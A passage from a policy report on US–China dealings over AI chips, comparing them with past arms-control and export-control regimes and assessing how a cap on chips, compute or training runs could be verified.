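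Lind and Mastanduno think controls on China will work less well than CoCom's controls on the Soviet bloc, partly because Chinese companies are better than the Soviet economy was at using the technology they obtain. The Soviet bloc also accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They suggest that controls may even speed up Chinese innovation. For AI hardware this looks too pessimistic so far, because the American lead in compute is probably growing. Their warning that controls would spread has held up better, as Washington has extended them from chips to memory and now to rented computing.

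Governments can also use technology denial as a bargaining tool. State Department officials sometimes wanted to ease the technology controls to encourage Moscow to accept arms control. Companies complained that this "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts. Lind and Mastanduno argue that trading controls away compromises their military purpose, though less is lost if the controls are already leaky.

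### What did the agreements depend on?

| Case | Side gaining ground | What the parties limited | How they checked | How long it lasted | Why it ended or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German talks, 1912 | Germany | Pace of battleship building (proposed) | Not settled | No agreement | Germany wanted a promise of neutrality |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan | Capital ships, at 5:5:3 | Notices and attachés | 14 years | Japan left |
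| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Soviet Union | Missiles and missile defences | Satellites | 5 years for missiles, 30 for defences | The missile limits expired; the United States left the ABM Treaty |
| NPT and nuclear suppliers | Soviet Union | Other countries' access | IAEA inspectors | Still in force | – |
| US–Japan chip agreement | Japan | Export prices, with a 20% market-share aim | Company costs and sales figures | 10 years | Computer makers objected to the price rules; the rest expired |
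| CoCom | Soviet Union | Sales to the Soviet bloc | Members' own licensing | 45 years | The Cold War ended |

The two agreements that capped the rivals' own weapons, the 1922 naval treaty and SALT I, covered large objects that took years to build. Negotiators chose what to limit partly by what they could see, which is why SALT I covered silos and not warheads. But easy observation was not enough to produce an agreement. British and German officials could count battleships as easily in 1912 as the naval powers could in 1922, yet they did not agree on limits.

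Rivals cooperated most durably when they had a common interest against third parties, and they gave up none of their own weapons to do so. But this cooperation also gave a rival access to the group's decisions and information. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia, a member of CoCom's much looser successor, has obstructed updates to the control lists and used shared information for intelligence gathering. China could do the same in a suppliers' group for chips.

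Agreement did not require parity either. Japan signed in 1922 with a fleet 55 percent the size of America's, while the Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1964, when it was behind, and accepted one after it had caught up. Each country's expectations about a race without limits explain its choices better than its relative strength does. Katō expected Japan to lose a race, whereas Soviet leaders in 1964 could expect to gain on the United States, as Tirpitz had hoped to gain on Britain. By the same logic, China's response to a proposal to freeze the ratio would depend on whether its leaders expect Huawei to catch up.

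The established power's expectations matter as well. The United States accepted lower missile numbers in 1972, when the Soviet Union was building about 200 land-based missiles a year and the United States was building none. It left the ABM Treaty thirty years later, when Russia could do little about it. Japan had left the Washington naval treaty when its leaders thought they would do better without it. Either side might leave a chip agreement for the same reason, so the terms of withdrawal would matter a great deal. The Washington treaty required two years' notice and SALT I only six months. A rival could use two years to expand chip production or at least build up a stockpile, but it could not build a factory in six months.

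## What have Washington and Beijing agreed since 2025?

Since 2025 the United States and China have agreed on trade truces, mineral supplies and talks about AI, but not on any limit on AI hardware. Most of their deals suspend restrictions that one side had recently imposed. The truces are short, and the latest extension lasts only two months.

### From the rare earth controls to the Busan truce

In early April 2025 Donald Trump announced steep tariffs on most of America's trading partners. China responded on 4 April by imposing its own tariffs and requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. By mid-April the American tariff on most Chinese goods was 145 percent and the Chinese tariff on American goods was 125 percent. The rare earth shortages that followed threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*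 (2026).

In a joint statement in Geneva on 12 May, the two governments agreed to cut these tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April. Washington soon complained that China was issuing rare earth licences too slowly, and in late May it restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After further talks in London, China agreed to approve more exports, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in July.

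A larger round of restrictions and threats that autumn also ended in a truce. On 29 September the Commerce Department's affiliates rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. On 9 October China announced its controls on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, then agreed to the truce when he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

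The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls worldwide, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028. The United States would cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspend the affiliates rule for a year, but it made no concession on AI chips.

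On technology, the Busan truce mostly took the two countries back to where they had been in early September. The affiliates rule was a month old and the new Chinese controls were three weeks old, while the older and more important measures, the American chip controls and China's April licensing system, stayed in place. Beijing can still withdraw even the general licences, which the White House presented as an end to China's mineral controls.

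### Why did so few licensed Nvidia chips reach China?

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the 2023 rules covered its A800. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The department reversed itself in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of the deal for rare earths. This is the clearest exchange of AI chips for minerals so far. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

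Beijing bargained for access to Nvidia's H20 chip but then made little use of it. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, officials judge each licence application for such chips on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exporter must certify that there is enough supply for American customers, and a third party in the United States must test the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the importer must vet its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.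 These conditions address the problem Kot described, that American officials cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones.

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, as Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports. The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100, so full deliveries would have come to

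750,000 / 880,000 = 85 percent

of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. At first no chips shipped at all. In July a US trade official said that very few had, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. His explanation is plausible, since a large supply of H200s would take customers from Huawei. Beijing also has reason to refuse the chips because large purchases would give Washington more leverage. A company that builds its systems around Nvidia's chips suffers more from a later ban than one that never bought them.

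Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries, so they needed the H200 less urgently. Washington restricted such rentals in November, so China's customs policy may yet change. Until it does, permission to buy H200s is a poor trade for rare earths, because Washington loses some of its lead if Chinese companies use the permission and gains little goodwill if they don't.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

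Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May 2026. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, called the outcome "a deal about the need to keep dealing". China's commerce ministry published its account of the results on 16 May, and the White House published its own a day later. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the ministry confirmed only some of the details in the American account.

The main result was two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the Board of Trade would manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", a category that excludes AI chips. China also approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy $17 billion of farm goods a year on top of the soybeans.

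China also promised to "address" American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Few such concerns would have remained if the general licences of 2025 had worked as the White House described. The new promise was vaguer than the old one because it set no quantity or date.

According to Stan, the leaders discussed AI safety but signed nothing on it, and the US trade representative said that chip export controls had not come up. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department issued guidance on those controls. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The requirement dated from 2023, so the guidance was more a reminder than an escalation,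 but the summit had clearly not made Washington reluctant to enforce its rules.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

Bessent announced on 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington, that the two countries would extend the truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, until 10 January 2027. He said the extension would give the governments "more time to see what we can do". *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy had no immediate comment and that a written statement from Xi did not mention a trade deal.

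Both governments published statements on 26 September, and Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) compares them. Both statements include a channel for AI incidents, a dialogue on AI in November and further work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. The Chinese foreign ministry also said that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. This is only a promise to sign, but it is more definite than anything the two governments have said about chips.

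The dialogue is officially called the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI. It is meant for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not define an incident when it described the incident channel. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Without an agreed definition, each government can decide which events to report, and the government responsible for an event will often have reason not to report it.

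In September 2026 the White House said the two sides were still working to return rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels". This was its third statement on the subject in under a year, and each claimed less than the one before. In November 2025 it described the controls as effectively gone, and in May 2026 it said China would address the shortages.

China kept some promises better than others. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, China was meeting its soybean target but was behind on the $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials said rare earth deliveries were also falling short. A numerical target makes a shortfall easy to prove, even though it doesn't guarantee delivery. Nobody has published a figure for an appropriate level of rare earths, so Beijing can reply that it is already supplying enough.

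### What each government refuses to discuss

Right after the summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the new dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Unlike Washington, Beijing publicly supports global governance of AI. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China offered to host its headquarters in Shanghai. But when people in the AI industry proposed a slowdown in 2026, Beijing called it fearmongering, according to Stan.

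A cap on compute would require both a slower build-up and some way of supervising it. Kratsios's objection would not rule out a purely bilateral cap that each country checked for itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles in 1972. Beijing's objection is more basic, because any cap strict enough to matter would slow at least one side down. Both positions could change, as the Soviet position on a missile freeze did.

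### New controls before the Shenzhen meeting

China proposed new export controls of its own three weeks after the September summit. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that developers have already published. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft would do little harm to American companies at present, but it would give Beijing a licensing system for AI that it could later tighten, or offer to relax in return for concessions.

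On 6 November, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Vice Premier He Lifeng that China had to immediately carry out its commitments on rare earths and farm goods. He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about American trade restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). The day before, China had made further farm purchases conditional on the tariff cuts that the leaders had discussed in September. Each side thus accused the other of falling short, but neither left the truce.

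The United States took its largest step days before the leaders met again. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. A think tank had forecast that overseas rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

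The Commerce Department's export control bureau said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the economic talks with China, so the rule was not the work of officials left out of the negotiations. This weakens the explanation given by Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, who attributed the friction to American agencies having "different practices".

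Domestic politics may explain the timing. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections. Congress was also scrutinising Nvidia because American officials had accused a woman close to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information.

### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions other safeguards but does not name them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.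 The new pledge covers far more decisions, which makes it harder to define. For example, a commander who approves an AI-generated list of targets arguably satisfies it.

The Chinese account was vaguer. It included promises of an action plan for "strategic stability" and of more cooperation on AI and drug controls (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry told reporters that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The White House had described the board as already operating in September.

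The leaders reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, including chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy. The two sides left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce for the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

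### Congress and the president's bargaining power

In July 2026, US lawmakers began adding three measures on chips to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The last committee chairman whose approval the measures needed gave it on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). A senior House Republican published the full text on 8 December.

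*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three measures in the bill. One would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and another would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. The third, the MATCH Act, would press allies to stop selling China several chipmaking tools that it can still buy. Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, says the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips.

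Washington doesn't allow Blackwell sales to China now, so the ban would limit what Trump can offer Beijing without changing what China can buy. A president can suspend a regulation as part of a truce, as Trump did with the affiliates rule, but cannot suspend a statute unless Congress has allowed it. The bill would make the American refusal to sell these chips more credible and an exchange of better chips for minerals less likely.

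### Which of the five kinds of arrangement have they made?

| Item | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software for rare earths, July 2025 | Exchange of access | Carried out |
| H20 chips for rare earths, July 2025 | Exchange of access | Washington allowed sales; Beijing discouraged purchases |
| Affiliates rule for China's October 2025 controls | Exchange of access | Both under suspension in a truce that ends on 10 January 2027 |
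| General licences for rare earths and other minerals | Supply promise | Incomplete, according to Washington |
| Pause in China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Supply promise | China extended it on 24 November |
| Board of Trade | Talks | First meeting on 13 November; tariff cuts not final |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Talks and incident channels | Both governments announced them; "incident" has no public definition |
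| Memorandum on military crises | Talks and incident channels | Promised in September |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | None of the five | Bessent announced it |
| Keeping AI hardware from third parties | Joint denial | Nothing agreed |
| Limits on chips, compute or training runs | Caps | Nothing agreed |

The table omits the H200 licences because the United States granted them without announcing a Chinese concession in return. The pledge on military decisions fits none of the five kinds well. Like a cap, it restricts the two powers themselves, but it limits how they use AI rather than how much hardware they have.

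The closest Washington and Beijing have come to jointly denying goods to others is on chemicals for making drugs. At Busan, China agreed to stop shipping certain chemicals used to make fentanyl to North America and to control exports of certain other chemicals to every country. In 2026 it added controls on two more. So Beijing is willing to control exports at Washington's request when the goods are of little value to it. AI chips are a harder case because China hopes to sell its own.

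Neither government appears to have proposed a cap or joint denial at any of these meetings, and chip controls did not come up in May. The empty rows therefore reflect what the two governments choose to bargain over and can't show how either would respond to a serious offer on hardware.

### Cooperation or mutual deterrence?

Some of this is ordinary cooperation. China can use soybeans and aircraft, and both armed forces benefit from a reliable way to reach each other. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might start with easy subjects such as farm trade, to show results and build trust.

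The truces on chips and minerals look more like mutual deterrence, in which each government holds back because the other could hurt it. Both prefer to suspend their measures until a fixed date instead of repealing them, so the threat remains. China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would have returned automatically on 27 November if Beijing had done nothing. That would have let China retaliate for the new American rule without announcing a new restriction, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) points out.

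China extended the pause three days before the deadline. The week before, its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures and said the American rule violated the two leaders' understandings. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described the extension as a way to preserve the truce while keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips went further.

If this was deterrence, it failed to prevent the rule on overseas data centres. Even a powerful threat can fail in this way. Suppose that if the truce ended, China would lose 4 units and the United States 10, and Washington would be forced to withdraw a chip rule that harms China by 3. Beijing would lose 4 to regain 3, so it tolerates the rule. After a second rule of the same size, it would lose 4 to regain 6, and retaliation would make sense. Washington can therefore tighten its controls in small steps, as in Fearon's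 account of salami tactics, up to a point that neither government can locate in advance. The defence bill could be the second step.

China can do the same with minerals. American officials complained about rare earth deliveries in May, September and November, but the shortfall was never bad enough for them to give up the truce. So both governments take a little more than the agreement seems to allow, each relying on the other's reluctance to end it.

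Beijing has reasons for patience besides deterrence. The Straits Times notes that Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and that China has put its hopes in Trump personally. Trump had just lobbied Nvidia to bring back Huang, who favours selling chips to China. Beijing may also be waiting for the result of an American investigation into Chinese overcapacity, which could lead to more tariffs. These motives would make China slower to retaliate than its control of rare earths alone would suggest, and some of them could disappear within a year.

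The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also less reassuring than it sounds. Neither superpower could escape its vulnerability to the other's missiles, which gave both a lasting interest in agreements like SALT I. But the United States is now paying for mines and refineries outside China, and China is paying for its own chips, memory and lithography machines. Each hopes to be less vulnerable in a few years, so each has good reason to extend a truce two months at a time and much less reason to sign anything it would still have to honour after its own supply chain was secure.

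## Could each side check that the other keeps to a chip limit?

A limit on chips would be much harder to monitor than a truce over tariffs or minerals, where importers notice at once when a duty goes up or a shipment fails to arrive. American officials can't easily tell how many processors a Chinese company has installed, and Chinese officials can't see what an American company is training. Each government would want ways to verify that the other was keeping the agreement, especially if it expected the other to gain more from cheating later.

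### Why an honest government might refuse inspectors

Rival governments could save a great deal of money by limiting arms together, but they rarely do. A government that meant to comply could prove it by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating can't be the whole reason. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that even honest governments often refuse inspections, because an inspector who can find banned weapons can also learn things that would help an enemy.

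In their model, one state could arm in secret while a rival watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that the rival can take away, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. If we ignore the discount on future gains, the state keeps the deal when

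[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ λ·G − k.

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, because the rival withdraws the reward when it detects an attempt or when the finished weapon appears. The right side is what the state can expect to gain. Suppose S is 1, G is 3 and k is 0.1. If a secret effort has a one-in-ten chance of quick success, the rival needs to detect only 11 percent of attempts. If the chance is three in ten, the rival needs to detect 71 percent. The faster a country could turn hidden chips into a real advantage, the better the checking has to be.

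Satellites and spies are sometimes enough to check compliance. Otherwise the deal needs inspections, which must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own forces. No deal is possible if adequate checking requires more openness than is safe. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

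Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because its leaders thought the United States would use the findings to help overthrow them. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman also examine the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but three settings are a small sample.

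### How do AI chips compare with warships and missiles?

To compare how hard technologies are to inspect, Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because an inspector who comes to look at one thing will see many others.

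| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects for a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with no inspections or restricted ones |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: almost no deals |

A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, so spies could tell the two apart without entering the shipyards. Missiles were at first harder to tell from space rockets. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, so the American proposal for a missile freeze called for inspections. These gave Moscow a second reason to reject the proposal, besides being behind in missiles. By the early 1970s missiles stood in silos and space rockets had grown larger, so satellites could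 tell them apart.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fall in that corner, and talks on them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, but they say most of the excluded technologies would belong there. AI chips fit the description because the same Nvidia processor can read hospital scans or help design a missile, and an inspector in a data centre would be close to customers' records, companies' models and perhaps military work.

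To check a cap on the number of chips, however, inspectors would only have to count them, not tell military from civilian use, though the cap would restrict hospitals as well as missile designers. Chips are also physical objects made in a few factories. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes chips and data centres as the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism is therefore more convincing for rules about what AI systems do than for rules about how many chips a country has.

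A technology can also change categories, as missiles did. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run finished models but are very inefficient at training new ones. Inspectors could then tell from the hardware that a use is permitted. Some of the chips companies now sell for running models are still too efficient at training for this to work.

### Following new chips from the factory

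Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware limit into three tasks: tracking new chips into monitored data centres, finding existing chips, and making sure monitored chips do only what the agreement allows.

New chips are the easiest to track. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors would record each chip there and follow it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's supply chain, and they doubt anyone could now build a secret plant for leading chips. If the tracking failed, governments could halt production at those plants.

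Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and they don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Both omissions matter, because Beijing claims Taiwan, where most of TSMC's advanced plants are, and would surely want a say in who inspects them. Even counting chips at SMIC could also show American inspectors how many working chips it gets from each wafer, a secret that would help Washington work out which export controls hurt most.

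### Finding the chips that already exist

An agreement would also have to cover millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and another 1.12 million to Chinese owners it could not name individually. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is only 5 percent of the world total but nearly as many as those 1.12 million Chinese chips, so the uncertainty would matter far more to a cap on China than to a cap on the United States.

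The simplest remedy is for owners to register their chips and where they keep them, and for inspectors to count a random sample. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up the registry and the inspections within a year. Cameras and checks at the entrances could then show whether chips had left a building.

Each side could also estimate where the other's chips are by having a server send each chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent puts the chip within roughly 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area down. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, so the method can be trusted only as far as that key is protected. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect it well enough against a determined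 government.

Undeclared data centres are the weakest point in checking a chip limit. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is large. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The threshold comes from one study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. The upper figure exceeds the estimated capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia.

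Whether a hidden site of that size would ruin an agreement depends on the limit. Under a national cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, a hidden 100,000 would be a breach of 1 percent, which the other side could probably live with. A cap on training runs is more sensitive. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above a limit somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. A hidden site with 10,000 of them would take

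10^25 / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days, to reach 10^25 operations. It would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. High limits are therefore much easier to check than low ones.

Better algorithms will make a chip limit harder to check, because they reduce the computing needed for a given ability and so put pressure on governments to lower the limit. A ban on the research behind such algorithms would be even harder to verify. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100s' worth of computing. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

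### Checking what a data centre is doing

Counting chips is enough to verify a cap on hardware. To verify a cap on training runs, each government also has to know what the other's chips are doing, and that information includes the most valuable secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. The scheme is about as reliable as the least reliable of the four answers.

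Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to answer these questions. Security features inside the chips could keep signed records of what they ran. Separate devices could sample the data that passes between chips, or measure how much power the chips draw. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

Inspectors could also repeat part of the work. A company would declare how it trained a model, and a small computing centre that both governments trusted would re-run random pieces to see whether the results matched. Suppose 5 percent of the declared pieces were false. If each re-run reliably exposed a false piece, then 50 of them would find at least one with a probability of

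1 − 0.95^50 = 92 percent.

A modest amount of re-running could therefore check a huge training run. But researchers have not yet shown that re-running reliably exposes false declarations, and the trusted centre would have to handle the code and models that companies guard most closely.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method if governments need something soon. Engineers would arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. But the restriction might hinder permitted uses such as generating video, and new training methods could make it less effective.

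The two countries would probably object to different checks. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a closed state, because outsiders know less about it to begin with. China would therefore have more to lose from foreigners inspecting its sites. American companies have the leading models, so the United States would have more to lose from any check that involved access to code.

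### How long would the checks take to develop?

| Check | Readiness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, with inspectors counting on site | Feasible now | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | Feasible now | Under 2 years |
| Location from reply times | Feasible, but needs secure keys | 2–4 years |
| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | Needs development | 1–2 years, plus about a year to produce and install |
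| Strong security inside new chips | Needs development | At least 2 years, perhaps 3–5 |
| Devices that sample data or measure power | Need development | No estimate |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable soon, with uncertain reliability | Little preparation |

The times come from Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in November 2024, and the last two rows come from Baker and colleagues, who describe readiness without giving dates. The two-year items may not be ready, even though two years have now passed. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems they list were getting little or no attention. They mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of devices, and $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware methods more generally. By comparison, they estimate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion.

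Support for this research has since grown. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton quotes a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

Methods that rely on people may become less useful in the meantime. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and it is hard to keep so many people quiet. But as AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer staff. It is also unclear how many employees in either country would report their own government to its main rival.

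### Which deals need the most checking?

Talks and incident channels need almost no verification. Each side can usually tell when the other has broken a supply promise or an exchange of access, provided that the agreement sets a quantity. Sales with conditions attached are the exception, because if Washington sells chips for civilian use only, it has to find out what the buyers do with them. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on use could replace sweeping bans on whole countries.

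Joint denial requires more checking, because each government has to know whether the other is letting chips through to third countries. But the inspectors would work mainly at factories, at ports and in the buyers' data centres, so both governments could keep their own laboratories closed. The nuclear powers similarly kept their own weapons closed to inspectors when they agreed to inspections of everyone else.

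How hard a chip limit is to verify depends on what it caps. Verifying a cap on production requires access to a few plants. Verifying a cap on the compute a country owns also requires a registry and a search for hidden sites. A cap on training runs is the hardest to verify because it requires all of this plus some knowledge of what the chips are being used for, though it may do the least harm to the two economies.

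When governments can't verify a limit on a technology, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting behaviour instead. For instance, two rivals could agree not to use AI for certain attacks, then watch for the effects of such attacks. Vaynman and Volpe admit that the rivals would detect a violation only after the damage was done.

### The dispute over tracking features in the H20

A dispute in 2025 suggests that the two governments would not both accept monitoring equipment even if it worked, although the technical proposals assume they would. That May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced American chips to have a way of verifying their location after export. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks. Both were meant to stop smuggling.

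On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the chip. The regulator cited the American proposals and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, said the chips also had no kill switches, and argued that building them in would be a gift to hackers.

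The regulator published no technical evidence when it summoned Nvidia, and Beijing had another reason to cast doubt on the H20, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. But the worry has some basis. A feature that lets Washington verify a chip's location also reveals where China's computing power is, and a chip that stops working without a foreign licence gives the licensor power over its owner. Baker and colleagues recommend that any such off switch require approval from several parties.

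They also propose getting around the problem of trust by having both countries use the same simple monitoring devices, separate from the chips, with a published design that they had perhaps developed together. Each country would oversee the manufacture of the devices used in its own data centres and take random samples apart to make sure nobody had added anything. China would then not have to rely on a feature built by an American company under American law, and the United States would not have to trust one from Huawei.

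The chip-tracking requirement in the American defence bill could make a shared system harder to negotiate by confirming Beijing's view that location checks exist to enforce American export controls. A joint trial in one ordinary commercial data centre in each country would introduce the technology better, and neither government would have to reveal much.

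## Would a danger shared by both sides change the calculation?

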